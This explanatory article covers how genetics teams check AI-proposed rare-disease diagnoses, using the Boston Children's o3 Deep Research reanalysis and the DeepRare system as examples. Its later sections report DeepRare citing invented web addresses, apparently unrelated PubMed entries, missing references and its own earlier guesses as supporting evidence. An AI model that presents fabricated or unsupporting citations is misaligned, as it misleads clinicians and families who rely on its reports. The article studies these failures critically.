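# How clinical genetics teams verify AI diagnoses they could not have reached themselves

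## What a genetic diagnosis claims, and why a team may be unable to find it

A genetic diagnosis is a claim that a specific change in a person's DNA caused their illness. Kyra was nine when her mother noticed that she no longer got as low in her karate stances. By 13 she was in a wheelchair and dependent on a ventilator, and nearly twenty years of tests and consultations produced no diagnosis. About a week before her 28th birthday, a genetic counsellor called with a diagnosis of myofibrillar myopathy, a rare muscle disease, due to a change in the HSPB8 gene, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026).

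An AI model had flagged that change in her old data during a study at Boston Children's Hospital, which produced 18 diagnoses from 376 unsolved cases. AI systems now propose explanations like this for many patients whom specialists could not diagnose. Clinical genetics teams treat each proposal as a candidate, an unconfirmed explanation, and check it before anyone tells the family. What they check depends on what the diagnosis claims.

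### Genes, variants and inheritance

DNA is a long chain of chemical letters called bases. The human genome has about 3 billion of them, and roughly 20,000 stretches of it are genes, most of which carry the instructions for making a protein. People inherit one set of genes from each parent, so they have two copies of nearly every gene. A variant is any place where a person's DNA differs from a standard reference sequence. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* puts the typical number of variants per person at 4.1 to 5.0 million, the vast majority of them common in the population.

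A variant can be a single swapped letter or a large missing piece. Kyra's was a frameshift. A cell reads a gene's letters in groups of three, so if one or two letters are added or lost, the cell misreads everything after that point.

Whether a variant causes illness depends partly on how many copies of the gene are altered. One altered copy is enough to cause a dominant disease, but a recessive disease requires both copies to be altered, so two healthy parents who each carry one damaging variant can have an affected child. Boys have only one copy of the genes on the X chromosome, so a single damaging variant in one of these genes can cause even a recessive disease.

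HSPB8 disease is dominant. *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025) notes that the variants causing it can also arise de novo, meaning that the child has the variant and neither parent does. Laboratories look for de novo variants by sequencing a trio, which is the child and both biological parents. A de novo variant in a sick child with healthy parents is an obvious candidate for the cause, but everyone has some. *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism* reports an average of about 70 new single-letter changes and six small insertions or deletions per genome.

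The search also depends on the patient's phenotype, or observable features, which clinicians record in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a structured vocabulary that gives each feature a code. In one case report, *Ocular and Systemic Phenotyping of Bardet–Biedel Syndrome Type 7 (BBS7)*, a single patient's list includes extra fingers or toes (polydactyly, HP:0010442), obesity (HP:0001513) and a degeneration of the retina called rod-cone dystrophy (HP:0000510). Software can then compare the list with the features seen in other patients with a given disease. There is no agreed minimum number of terms, but *Five-year outcomes of next-generation sequencing implementation at a Brazilian public health system* cites five well-chosen terms as a practical threshold.

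Codes leave out a lot of clinical detail. In *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes*, Hamosh (2026) wants to know what kind of seizures a patient has, when they began, and which features a doctor looked for and did not find. Ada Hamosh is the scientific director of OMIM, the standard catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders.

### From 500,000 rows to a short list

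Alan Beggs directs the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, the group at Boston Children's that studied Kyra's case. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded panel discussion, he said an analyst starts with a table of perhaps 500,000 rows, one for each variant, with 20 to 30 columns on how common the variant is, which gene it might affect and how likely it is to do damage. (A whole genome has several million variants, so some have presumably been filtered out already.) The analyst first removes the variants that are common in the population, since a change that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a severe rare disease. That leaves several thousand variants, at most about 10,000, in 500 to 1,000 genes.

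Further filters vary between groups. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, the default settings keep a variant only if its frequency in the population is 1.5% or less, it alters or disables a protein, nobody has classified it as benign, and its pattern in the family fits a known form of inheritance. When the parents' DNA is missing, the analysts tighten the limits on frequency and effect. They also require either that the patient's features overlap with those known for the gene or that the variant is already recorded as disease-causing. Any of these rules can discard the variant that causes the disease. For instance, a filter for protein changes may drop a variant that lies far from the protein-coding letters but still disrupts a gene.

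Someone still has to review the remaining variants. Catherine Brownstein, who runs gene discovery at the Manton Center, told the same OpenAI panel that she starts with the known disease genes, then looks for de novo variants, then genes in which the child inherited one variant from each parent, and then large deletions and duplications. For each promising variant, she consults databases and reads the literature on the gene. Sometimes she spends several hours on a variant before finding a reason it cannot be the cause, and then starts on the next.

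There are far more known disease genes than one specialist can know well. *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations* (Kayaalp, Kars and colleagues, 2026) merged two catalogues and counted 4,591. A university course page, *How many diseases are linked to specific genes?* (2020), updated from OMIM's counters, gave 5,045 genes and 7,091 diseases with a known molecular basis on January 26, 2026. Beggs put the number of disease genes at 8,000 to 9,000, but that is probably closer to a count of diseases.

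### Four claims in one diagnosis

"Kyra has myofibrillar myopathy because of a variant in HSPB8" sounds like one statement. It contains four:

1. The variant is really there, in her DNA.
2. The variant damages the gene or what the gene makes.
3. Damage of that kind to that gene causes this disease.
4. The disease explains this patient's illness.

Any one of them can be false while the others hold, and each needs its own evidence.

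Sequencing errors can look exactly like variants, especially where the machine has read a position only a few times. In the three-generation family study, an estimated 4.5% of de novo calls were false, even after quality filtering. If a misread letter falls in a gene that fits the patient's symptoms, it can suggest a convincing diagnosis based on a variant the patient does not have. Laboratories therefore often repeat the reading with a second method. In *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, the teams confirmed every finding by Sanger sequencing, an older technique that reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time.

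A variant that is truly present in a patient may have no effect. Rashed and colleagues describe a Spanish survey of 163 people with an inherited disease of the motor nerves, one of whom carried a single-letter change in HSPB8. Variants in HSPB8 are an established cause of that disease, but the significance of this one was unknown. A variant can also cause harm without disabling the protein. The HSPB8 frameshifts behind the muscle disease make the protein too long. Researchers first suspected that patients had too little working protein, but later experiments showed that the elongated protein is itself toxic. A test that measured only the amount of protein could miss this toxicity.

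The link between a gene and a disease is a claim about people in general, and it can be wrong even when a patient has a clearly damaging variant. To accept a new link, Hamosh asks for the variant to be present in affected relatives and absent from unaffected ones, and for laboratory evidence too if the symptoms are nonspecific. One of her slides reads, "De Novo is not enough." Expert panels grade these links separately from any single patient's variant. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* (Broeren, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) assessed 111 of them. A diagnosis also has to name the right disease, because about 30% of disease genes cause more than one.

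A damaging variant in a disease gene is weak evidence by itself that someone has found the cause of a particular patient's illness. Beggs recalled a sick child who had inherited from the mother a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The finding was real and mattered to the family, whose women had a history of breast cancer, but it was incidental to the child's illness. Many carriers of disease-causing variants never fall ill. Using an automated classifier, Kayaalp and colleagues estimate that the average person carries 4.7 variants that count as disease-causing or probably so, and has 1.66 genotypes compatible with a genetic disease, for example one altered copy of a gene where the disease is dominant. The estimates fall to about 2.0 and 0.5 when they count only variants that ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' classifications, already lists as disease-causing.

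The match can take a lot of judgement, as it did in Kyra's case. OpenAI notes that the HSPB8 finding did not perfectly fit the gene's best-known disorder. Most published patients fell ill as adults, but *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* has since described three with early onset and severe breathing problems. Those cases make a childhood case like Kyra's easier to accept.

### Why specialists miss answers

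The phrase "could not have reached" a diagnosis can mean several things, and how well a team can check the diagnosis depends on which one applies.

Often the team did not have time to find the diagnosis. About 5,000 families have enrolled with the Manton Center, and Beggs estimates that 2,000 still lack a diagnosis. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Brownstein spent six years of her PhD on one family. Nobody can give 2,000 families that much time, let alone return to each of them every year.

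Knowledge is also scattered among specialists. Beggs and Brownstein each know a different small set of genes well. Some diseases are so rare that a specialist may never see a case. *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (Anthony, 2026) cites a patient charity's count of only 60 published cases of Kyra's disease. Records are scattered too, and seven of the 18 diagnoses at Boston Children's already existed somewhere outside the research team's own files.

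In other cases the necessary knowledge did not exist yet. Researchers tied HSPB8 to nerve disease in 2004 but first described the muscle disease in 2016, roughly a decade after Kyra's first symptoms. OMIM adds about 250 new phenotypes a year, so a case that was unsolvable at first review may become easy later even if the patient's data haven't changed. Re-examining old data using new knowledge is called reanalysis, and it was the purpose of the Boston study.

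A model may make an inference that the experts would not have made. The model in Boston suggested that a small deletion in the S1PR1 gene might explain a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No," but she then read the papers the model had pieced together and found the reasoning solid. She still thought that she or a motivated colleague could have made the connection with unlimited time. The link remains a hypothesis that needs laboratory work.

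Teams had mostly missed the confirmed diagnoses for the more ordinary reasons: they had too little time, the knowledge was scattered, or the relevant discovery came after the first review. In several of the 18 cases, public databases already listed the variant as disease-causing or probably so, and a competent geneticist looking at the right record could probably have recognised the answer. There is much less evidence about whether teams can reliably check an inference they could not make themselves even with all the material in front of them.

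### The team, and the difference between finding and checking

Several professions share the work. A bioinformatician turns the raw sequence into the table of variants and maintains the filters. A laboratory scientist confirms that a variant is present and weighs the evidence that it does harm. The clinical geneticist, a physician, examines the patient and judges whether the proposed disease fits. A genetic counsellor explains the result to the family, including what it means for relatives and future children. Teams add other specialists as the disease requires. *A multidisciplinary RNA-guided approach to complement genomic analysis of unsolved patients*, a study of immune disorders, had rheumatologists and a specialist in children's infections on its team.

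Clinical laboratories follow a standard set of rules, the ACMG/AMP framework, to classify each variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. They choose the class by adding up evidence, which newer versions of the rules express in points. Uncertain results are the norm. When Kayaalp and colleagues ran their classifier on about 19.5 million variants in disease genes, about 73% came out as uncertain and only 3% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A variant's class is the same whoever carries it, so a patient can have a pathogenic variant and an illness with a different cause, as in Beggs's example of the breast cancer variant.

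This work is much easier when someone has already named a candidate. Suppose that ruling a variant in or out takes three hours. Checking 5,000 variants would take 15,000 hours, more than seven years of full-time work, while checking the two to six candidates that the model in Boston usually proposed would take 18 hours at most. In practice, analysts start with the most likely variants and stop when they run out of time, which is one way to miss an answer. Brownstein told Spichak that having the variant presented to her was much quicker than going into the sequence to find it.

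Checking can still be slow. Some candidates need DNA from relatives or months of experiments, and confirming a new disease gene may require patients from other countries. Checking can also rule out a wrong candidate without identifying the right one, and Beggs warned that sometimes none of the model's suggestions is correct. If all six fail, the team has ruled out only those six, and the cause may still be among the thousands of variants the model did not suggest.

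## One study from start to finish: 376 unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Kyra was one of 376 patients in a study that Jaech and colleagues published in NEJM AI on June 18, 2026. The Manton Center did the work in 2025 with Harvard University and OpenAI. The team used o3 Deep Research, a general-purpose OpenAI system that searches the literature and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

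The cases came from four groups: children with neurodevelopmental conditions, people with rare neuromuscular diseases, young people with early psychosis, and children who had died suddenly and without explanation. It is unclear how thoroughly specialists had already searched them. OpenAI writes that many had been through several commercial or hospital pipelines and discussions among specialists. But Beggs said that in many cases the center had examined the data years ago, with the knowledge of the time, and had not had a chance to go back. Both can be true of a group this large. The difference matters because a new diagnosis is less surprising in a case that nobody has reviewed for years than in one reviewed recently.

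### The packet and the prompt

For each case, the team prepared a packet without the patient's name or other identifying details. It contained the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, a filtered table of variants, and sometimes a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. The table gave each variant's rarity, predicted effect and ClinVar classification, along with the quality of the sequencing signal in each family member. Most packets included data from both parents.

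The model received a filtered list of variants, not the raw sequence. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI and a co-author, said on the OpenAI panel that the team spent a lot of effort on curation and gave the model perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 variants per case, so the model depended on filters much as a human analyst does.

In the prompt, the researchers asked the model for the most plausible single-gene explanation and its reasoning. The model had to connect the patient's features, the inheritance pattern, the evidence on the variant and the published literature, so that reviewers could check its argument as well as the gene it named. The researchers also warned it against mistakes it had made in earlier trials, such as trusting a variant that the sequencing machine had read only a few times.

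Each case took the model about six to 10 minutes, according to Anthony. At that speed, one pass through all 376 cases takes 38 to 63 hours of running time.

### Practice on solved cases

The team first tried the workflow on patients whose diagnoses they already knew, running the model twice on each case. In 51 cases of various rare conditions, the model found the correct gene and variant both times for 48 (94%). In 57 neuromuscular cases, it gave the correct diagnosis both times for 45 (79%).

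A third set consisted of 15 genomes from long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in much longer pieces than the usual method. The model identified the correct gene in all 15, but it found the disease-causing variants in both copies of the gene in only 12. A recessive disease requires variants in both copies, so a diagnosis that identifies only one is incomplete.

These results probably make the model look better than it would on new cases. The team used the solved cases to improve the prompt, and Shringarpure described the share of correct answers rising to 80 or 90% as they did. A better test would use solved cases that the team had not used for tuning. Solved cases may also be easier than unsolved ones. Laboratories often submit variants to ClinVar after reporting them, and the packet had a column for ClinVar classifications, so in some cases the table may have nearly revealed the answer.

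The model also gave its answers a confidence score. The average minimum score, presumably the lower one from each pair of runs, was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. The team used the scores to decide which candidates to examine first and did not treat them as probabilities. That was sensible because correct answers are much rarer among unsolved cases than solved ones, so the same score can mean a different chance of being right.

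A hypothetical example shows how much that matters. Suppose the score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in solved and unsolved cases, with 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones scoring high in each group. If the model is right in 86 of 100 solved cases, about 69 correct answers and one or two wrong ones will score high, so a high-scoring answer is almost always right. If it is right in 18 of 376 unsolved cases, about 14 correct answers and 36 wrong ones will score high, so more than two-thirds of high-scoring answers are wrong.

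### The case where the team was wrong

Brownstein said the team knew the model was ready after it got 19 of 20 solved cases right. "When we looked at the one that it got wrong," she told Spichak, "we were wrong." The patient had two things going on, and the model had caught both, while the team had been looking at only one variant. This set of 20 does not match any of the three sets in OpenAI's written account, so it may have been an early batch.

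*Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* cites studies in which about 5% of diagnosed patients had two or more genetic diseases. Among 1,303 patients at Boston Children's whose laboratory reports named a cause, only 37 (2.8%) had causes in more than one gene, and the paper suggests that the hospital may be missing some of these cases. A team can easily miss a second disease because, once it has found a variant that explains most of a patient's symptoms, it has little reason to keep looking and may attribute the remaining symptoms to an unusual form of the first disease.

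The discovery also shows a weakness in the practice test. The team scored the model against the team's past diagnoses, and re-examined this one because the model's answer was different. If the model had also missed the second disease, the case would have counted as a success. Brownstein does not mention a similar re-examination of the other 19, so they could still contain an error that the model and the team both made.

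The model also sometimes proposed two genes among the unsolved cases, although the prompt asked for a single-gene cause. In one patient, variants in LAMA2 and FOXP1 together helped to explain the muscle and neurodevelopmental symptoms. In another, the explanation was digenic, meaning that variants in two genes, here TTN and SRPK3, act together to cause a disease.

### From candidate to diagnosis

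At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate the model proposed for the unsolved cases. They classified the variants under the ACMG/AMP framework and settled disagreements by consensus. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if it met all of these conditions:

- Qualified experts had reviewed the evidence.
- The variant's class was pathogenic or likely pathogenic.
- A laboratory with CLIA certification, which US law requires for tests used in patient care, had confirmed the variant.
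- The clinical team had returned the result to the family.

This strict definition excludes any variant that the rules still class as uncertain, even if everyone on the team finds it convincing. It also excludes the S1PR1 hypothesis about vitiligo.

OpenAI does not give the number of candidates that failed. Beggs mentioned in passing that there were two to six per case, which allows a rough estimate, though not one the study itself reported. For 376 cases, that would be 752 to 2,256 candidates. About 20 became part of a diagnosis, which leaves roughly 730 to 2,240 that did not, or about 40 to 125 for every diagnosis. A few of these remaining candidates are still under investigation.

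A separate reanalysis program at the same hospital did measure review time. *Scaling genomic reanalysis* describes a small neural network, trained on past laboratory reports, that scored the variants of 2,144 patients and flagged 310 of them. A bioinformatician spent an average of five minutes on each flagged variant. If the language model's candidates took as long, two reviewers would have needed 125 to 376 hours in total, or about 7 to 21 hours per diagnosis. The actual time could be much longer, because someone has to read the papers cited in the language model's reports, and ruling out a single variant can take hours.

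The bioinformatician in that program rejected 253 of the 310 variants, 169 of them because the patient's features did not match those known for the gene. Another 37 did not fit the disease's pattern of inheritance, 25 were rejected after a check of the underlying sequence reads, and 22 were rejected because computer predictions suggested they were harmless. Most of the rejections were therefore about whether the disease fit the patient. A language model that reads the patient's features and the literature together ought to make fewer such mistakes, but the Boston study did not publish a comparable breakdown.

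### Eighteen diagnoses, eleven of them new

The review ended with 18 diagnoses, a yield of 4.8%. The counts in this table come from OpenAI. The 95% confidence intervals were calculated from those counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Neuromuscular | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 2.6% to 15.7% |
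| Sudden unexpected death | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 3.7% to 37.9% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 3.0% to 7.4% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of patients. More than half of the cases were sudden deaths, which produced only two diagnoses. Without them, the yield would be 16 in 176, or 9.1%. OpenAI notes that patients in some groups are more likely than those in others to have a single-gene cause, so the low yield in sudden deaths may be weak evidence of how well the model performs. The early psychosis group had the highest yield, but with only 15 patients, its interval is too wide to rank it against the other groups.

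Seven of the 18 diagnoses were what the study calls "rediscoveries", meaning that clinicians elsewhere had already made them. OpenAI states this, and NBC News Clone's *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* (2026), a reformatted copy of an NBC News story, also counts them among the 18. The paper's abstract is less clear because it lists rediscoveries as a secondary output, which could suggest that they were additional. Excluding the rediscoveries leaves 11 new diagnoses in 376 cases, or 2.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 5.2%.

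Other clinicians had independently reached the same diagnoses in the seven cases, so these cases add nothing to the number of patients with a diagnosis. Brownstein argued that they still matter to the center, because it can contact those patients as soon as a treatment appears. They are also good evidence that the model's answers can be right. The research team did not have the other clinicians' conclusions in its files, so the seven cases amount to an accidental blind test. However, only the successes came to light. If another 20 patients had outside diagnoses that the model missed, the team might not know.

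OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a customer story from May 2026, advertises a much larger number, "40+" diagnoses of rare conditions that had gone unresolved. The story covers the hospital's use of AI in general, and its count may include patients outside the study. OpenAI's account of expert review and laboratory confirmation is about the study's 18 diagnoses.

### A deletion missing from the table

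For one of the early psychosis diagnoses, the variant table had a run of low-quality entries on chromosome 22, which an analyst would normally distrust. The patient also had heart, immune, neurodevelopmental and psychiatric problems. The table didn't list a deletion, but the model combined the entries with the symptoms and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing at a position called 22q11.2. People with this deletion have DiGeorge syndrome, which can cause all of these problems.

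A missing piece of DNA can show up as bad data. The sequencing machine reads many short fragments from both copies of a chromosome. If one copy lacks a stretch, all the fragments from that region come from the other copy, so there are only about half as many. Software designed for two copies can then mark its calls there as unreliable. Although one such call usually means nothing, a long run of them in a patient with the right symptoms is a clue that DNA is missing.

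Most safeguards against false variants would discard that clue. Reviewers in the hospital's other program rejected 25 variants over read quality, and the prompt for o3 Deep Research included a warning about variants with too few reads. The model apparently did not need any individual call to be correct, because it treated the calls' poor quality as a sign of something else.

The team confirmed the deletion with follow-up genome sequencing. This was a strong check because it did not depend on the model's argument. If sequencing had shown two intact copies of the region, it would have ruled out the hypothesis, however well it fitted the symptoms. The reviewers could test the inference this way even if they could not have made it themselves.

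One such success does not show how often the model can do this. The study did not systematically evaluate structural variants (large deletions, duplications and rearrangements), which include the deletion in this case. It also did not evaluate repeat expansions (a short sequence repeated too many times), changes deep in the non-coding parts of genes, or mosaicism (a variant carried by only some of a person's cells). The 22q11.2 deletion is also well known, and a geneticist knows what test to order once someone points to the region.

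### No comparison group

The researchers did not measure the time the model saved, the cost of the work, clinicians' effort, the burden of false candidates or changes in patients' care. Spichak reports that the hospital plans to measure all of these in further work. Reviewers could see the model's confidence scores, which may have biased their judgments.

The study had no comparison arm either. Measuring what the model added would require giving the same cases, with the same up-to-date databases, to analysts working without it. Those analysts would very likely solve some of the 18, since Brownstein herself described some of the answers as "a no-brainer."

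An audience member at the OpenAI event asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. Shringarpure answered that data integration was "definitely important" and that he did not remember whether the team had tested any other models. Without such a test, it is difficult to say whether the gain depended on o3 Deep Research in particular or came mainly from assembling 376 old files and having them reviewed at all.

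No one knows how many answers the model missed in the 358 cases that remained unsolved after the study. Some of those patients may have a disease gene that nobody has discovered, or an illness without a single genetic cause. Others may have had the right variant in the table. The practice cases suggest that the model overlooks some answers that are there, since it failed to give the correct diagnosis twice in 12 of the 57 neuromuscular cases.

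### Reanalysis without a language model

*Scaling genomic reanalysis* cites published studies in which other teams, using different tools, diagnosed between 2% and 31% of previously unsolved cases after one to five years. OpenAI notes that gains are usually in the single digits when specialists have already reviewed the cases extensively, and that higher yields tend to come from studies that include new cases or well-known disorders awaiting confirmation.

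*Systematic reanalysis of clinical genome sequencing data*, a conference abstract on 351 newborns who had been in intensive care, may be the closest comparison. Three to five years after the original reports, analysts reprocessed the data and reviewed the variants that Emedgene, a commercial AI ranking program, had marked as most likely. They made new diagnoses in 14 babies, reported as about 4%. But 91 of the 351 already had a diagnosis and were included to test the pipeline. Among the 260 unsolved cases, the yield was 5.4% (interval 3.2% to 8.8%), very close to the 4.8% in Boston.

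Most of the newborns' updated reports resulted from knowledge that became available after the first report. New publications linking a gene or a variant to a disease accounted for 60% of the updates, and revised ClinVar entries for another 20%. Better detection of variants, new clinical information and additional expert review accounted for 6.7% each. Seven of the 67 babies whose first report had listed an uncertain variant got a diagnosis, compared with seven of the 193 whose first report had been negative.

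Emedgene marked an average of 12 variants per baby as most likely, at least twice as many as o3 Deep Research usually proposed. The language model also supplied a written argument for its candidates. The shorter list and the written argument are advantages for a reviewer, but they concern the amount of work per case, which neither study measured.

The neural network at Boston Children's had a lower yield. Clinicians judged that it had found a likely cause in 33 of 2,144 patients, or 1.5%. Its designers had set it to flag few variants, and it flagged none in 88% of patients. This gave reviewers much less to check, with about nine flagged variants for each patient with a likely cause, compared with an estimated 40 to 125 candidates per diagnosis for the language model.

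Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the two projects counted differently. The neural-network project counted 33 successes based on the clinicians' judgement. At the time of publication, only one of those patients had received a laboratory report with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, while five had reports of uncertain variants and 15 were still in progress. Of the other 12, five already had the finding from research, five had lost touch with the hospital and two had died. By the stricter definition in the language-model study, the yield so far was one. But reviewers had excluded nine flagged variants because they were already in the patients' medical records, and the language-model study would probably have counted some of those as rediscoveries.

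These figures don't show whether a language model finds more or fewer diagnoses than other forms of reanalysis. The Boston patients may have been harder to diagnose than the newborns, since many had been through several reviews. NBC News Clone quotes Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not involved in the research, calling a 5% yield "truly meaningful" and suggesting that the model could help to screen large backlogs. It could be useful for that despite the modest yield, as long as reviewing wrong candidates doesn't take up the time saved.

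For some patients, more reading will not help because the existing data do not show the cause clearly enough. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes six families whose cases remained unsolved after extensive testing. The team discussed them in weekly meetings for a year and added long-read sequencing, RNA measurements and other tests as each case required. Three families got a diagnosis, and two more had strong candidates. One diagnosis was a deletion of 119,000 bases in the TTN gene, which an earlier search of the patient's short-read data had missed. The team warns against treating three in six as a general yield. It had chosen the families partly because enough relatives were available to test, and few hospitals could give every unsolved case a year of meetings.

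## Checking the AI's explanation and its sources

The reviewers in Boston received an argument for each candidate, which they could read before ordering any test. Other diagnostic systems built on language models produce similar output, typically a ranked list of diseases or genes with the reasons for each, the sources for those reasons, and sometimes a record of every database query the system made.

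A reader can easily compare the symptoms in the explanation with the patient's record and rerun a recorded query. Citations take longer to check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A working link shows only that the source exists. The ranking is the hardest part to check because it depends on how much weight the model gave to each finding, and no database lists the correct weights.

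### How DeepRare arrives at a list

DeepRare is a diagnostic system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xinhua Hospital. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe it in unusual detail, including its prompts and some of its failures. It works in five steps:

1. Phenotype coding: a language model picks out the patient's features from a doctor's notes, and a matching program converts each one to the closest HPO term. Features without a close match are lost.
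2. Retrieval: the system searches the web, the medical literature and disease catalogues, and looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases. It also collects suggestions from two older diagnostic programs and from a language model that sees only the patient's features.
3. Variant ranking: if there are sequence data, an established program called Exomiser scores the variants on rarity, predicted damage and fit with the patient's features.
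4. Tentative list: a central language model combines all this material into a list of five diseases.
5. Self-check: the system looks up each disease on the list, and the model judges whether it is the correct diagnosis for this patient. If the model rejects all of them, the process starts again with a deeper search.

The model then writes its reasons and references for the remaining diseases.

An error in coding a patient's record can affect every later step. Physicians compared DeepRare's coding of 366 patient records with experts' manual coding. They judged DeepRare's version incorrect in 13.1% of records and better than the experts' in 19.3%. In one error, the model coded "autoinflammatory syndrome" as sepsis, a very different condition. An explanation based on a wrong code can still be internally consistent, so a reviewer should compare the codes with the original notes before reading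 further.

### Five specialists and 163 cases

Researchers usually score these systems by Recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct answer comes first, and Recall@5, the share in which it is among the first five. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five physicians on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital. Each physician had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases and could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare's Recall@1 was 64.4%, against an average of 54.6% for the physicians, and its Recall@5 was 78.5%, against 65.6%.

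DeepRare and the physicians both worked only from HPO terms extracted from outpatient notes, and patients in the hospital's full test set had an average of four terms each. The physicians could not examine the patient, ask about the family or order a test. The result is good evidence that DeepRare can beat specialists at naming a disease from a short list of terms, but that is a small part of a specialist's work. The Recall@5 comparison was also slightly unfair to the physicians, because they could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident.

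DeepRare could also search records of 4,845 earlier patients from the same hospital. In about 150 Xinhua cases whose diagnoses did not appear in those records, its Recall@1 was 37.3%, compared with 58.3% on the hospital's full test set. Much of that drop is probably because the diseases were harder to diagnose, since the language model's score without DeepRare also fell, from 42.4% to 26.1%. Still, patients who have gone years without a diagnosis are more likely to resemble the harder group.

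In 168 Xinhua patients with sequence data, DeepRare's Recall@1 rose from 39.9% with the phenotype alone to 69.1% when it could also use the variants. Exomiser alone reached 55.9%. At a second hospital, in Hunan, DeepRare's lead was smaller, with 63.6% against Exomiser's 58.0%.

DeepRare ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and newer models would probably do better. In the comparison with the physicians, DeepRare's first answer was wrong in 58 of 163 cases, so a reviewer needs some way to recognise wrong answers.

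### What the 95.4% measured

Checking the sources is one way to look for wrong answers. Ten physicians checked the references in 180 of DeepRare's cases, with three reviewing each case. They counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnosis. Average reference accuracy was 95.4%.

The physicians were scoring references, and a good article about Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease, is relevant to a diagnosis of Sjögren's syndrome even if the patient doesn't have it. Other accounts describe the result as agreement with the system's reasoning. The abstract of the Nature version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports 95.4% "agreement on its reasoning chains", and LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that the specialists agreed with the system's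 logic 95.4% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that most references given for wrong diagnoses were still good. DeepRare's average Recall@1 in its public tests was about 57%, so if the 180 cases were similar, its first answer was wrong in about 43% of them. Even if every bad reference came from those cases, about 89% of the references in them would still have been good.

The physicians found two main kinds of bad reference. Some had invented web addresses, and others were irrelevant to the true disease because the model had reached a wrong diagnosis.

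DeepRare has an automatic filter for the first kind. The filter sends a request to each web address and removes the link if the address is malformed or the server returns an error. It does not read the page, so it cannot check whether the page supports the claim.

One of the published failures shows why that matters. The patient had hypophosphatasia, an inherited bone disease, and DeepRare put Sjögren's syndrome first. Its references included PubMed entries 12345678 and 23456789. Those look like made-up numbers, but the output lists titles for them: a declaration on population policy and a study of head and neck cancer. If the entries are real, a filter that only tests whether a page responds would let them through. (The printed references carry notes calling them irrelevant, so someone seems to have edited the output before publication.)

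In another failure, the references were relevant but did not support the claim. A newborn with a dangerous build-up of ammonia had CPS1 deficiency, but DeepRare ranked OTC deficiency, a related disease, first. It cited a similar case in support, but the patient in that case had a third disease, propionic acidemia. Three of the 11 references were "LLM-generated diagnoses", suggestions a language model had made earlier in the process, so they added no independent evidence. The text also cited references 12 to 15, which were missing from the list.

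Some AI models invent references far more often than others. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine models on surgical information and found no invented references from five of them, including Grok 4, but a 34% rate from the older Grok 3. Better models may largely solve that problem, but a real reference can still fail to support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites an earlier test, SourceCheckup, in which answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could search for sources.

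A hospital could have a program check every citation instead of asking physicians to read a sample. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which compares the two approaches, argues that neither can simply replace the other. A program can cover every case, while a physician is better able to notice that a real paper has little to do with the patient.

### Wrong diagnoses with few wrong facts

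Zhao and colleagues also randomly sampled 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's first five answers. In these cases, DeepRare had only the patients' phenotypes, not their DNA. Three specialists reviewed each case and classified the failure.

| Type of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 | 41.0% |
| Chose a disease that looks very similar | 77 | 38.5% |
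| Chose a different but related disease | 31 | 15.5% |
| Got a fact wrong | 5 | 2.5% |
| Linked evidence to the wrong conclusion | 5 | 2.5% |

Under this classification, factual errors and faulty use of evidence were the main problem in only 10 of the 200 cases. Even a reviewer who checked each fact and link separately without making a mistake could have found nothing decisive in the other 190.

DeepRare misdiagnosed the hypophosphatasia case because it weighed the evidence incorrectly. The patient had severe skeletal disease and low alkaline phosphatase, a combination that points strongly to hypophosphatasia. DeepRare gave more weight to the patient's general pain and positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which are common in autoimmune disease but not specific to it. Replacing the irrelevant references with excellent papers on Sjögren's syndrome would have made the explanation look better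 without correcting the diagnosis.

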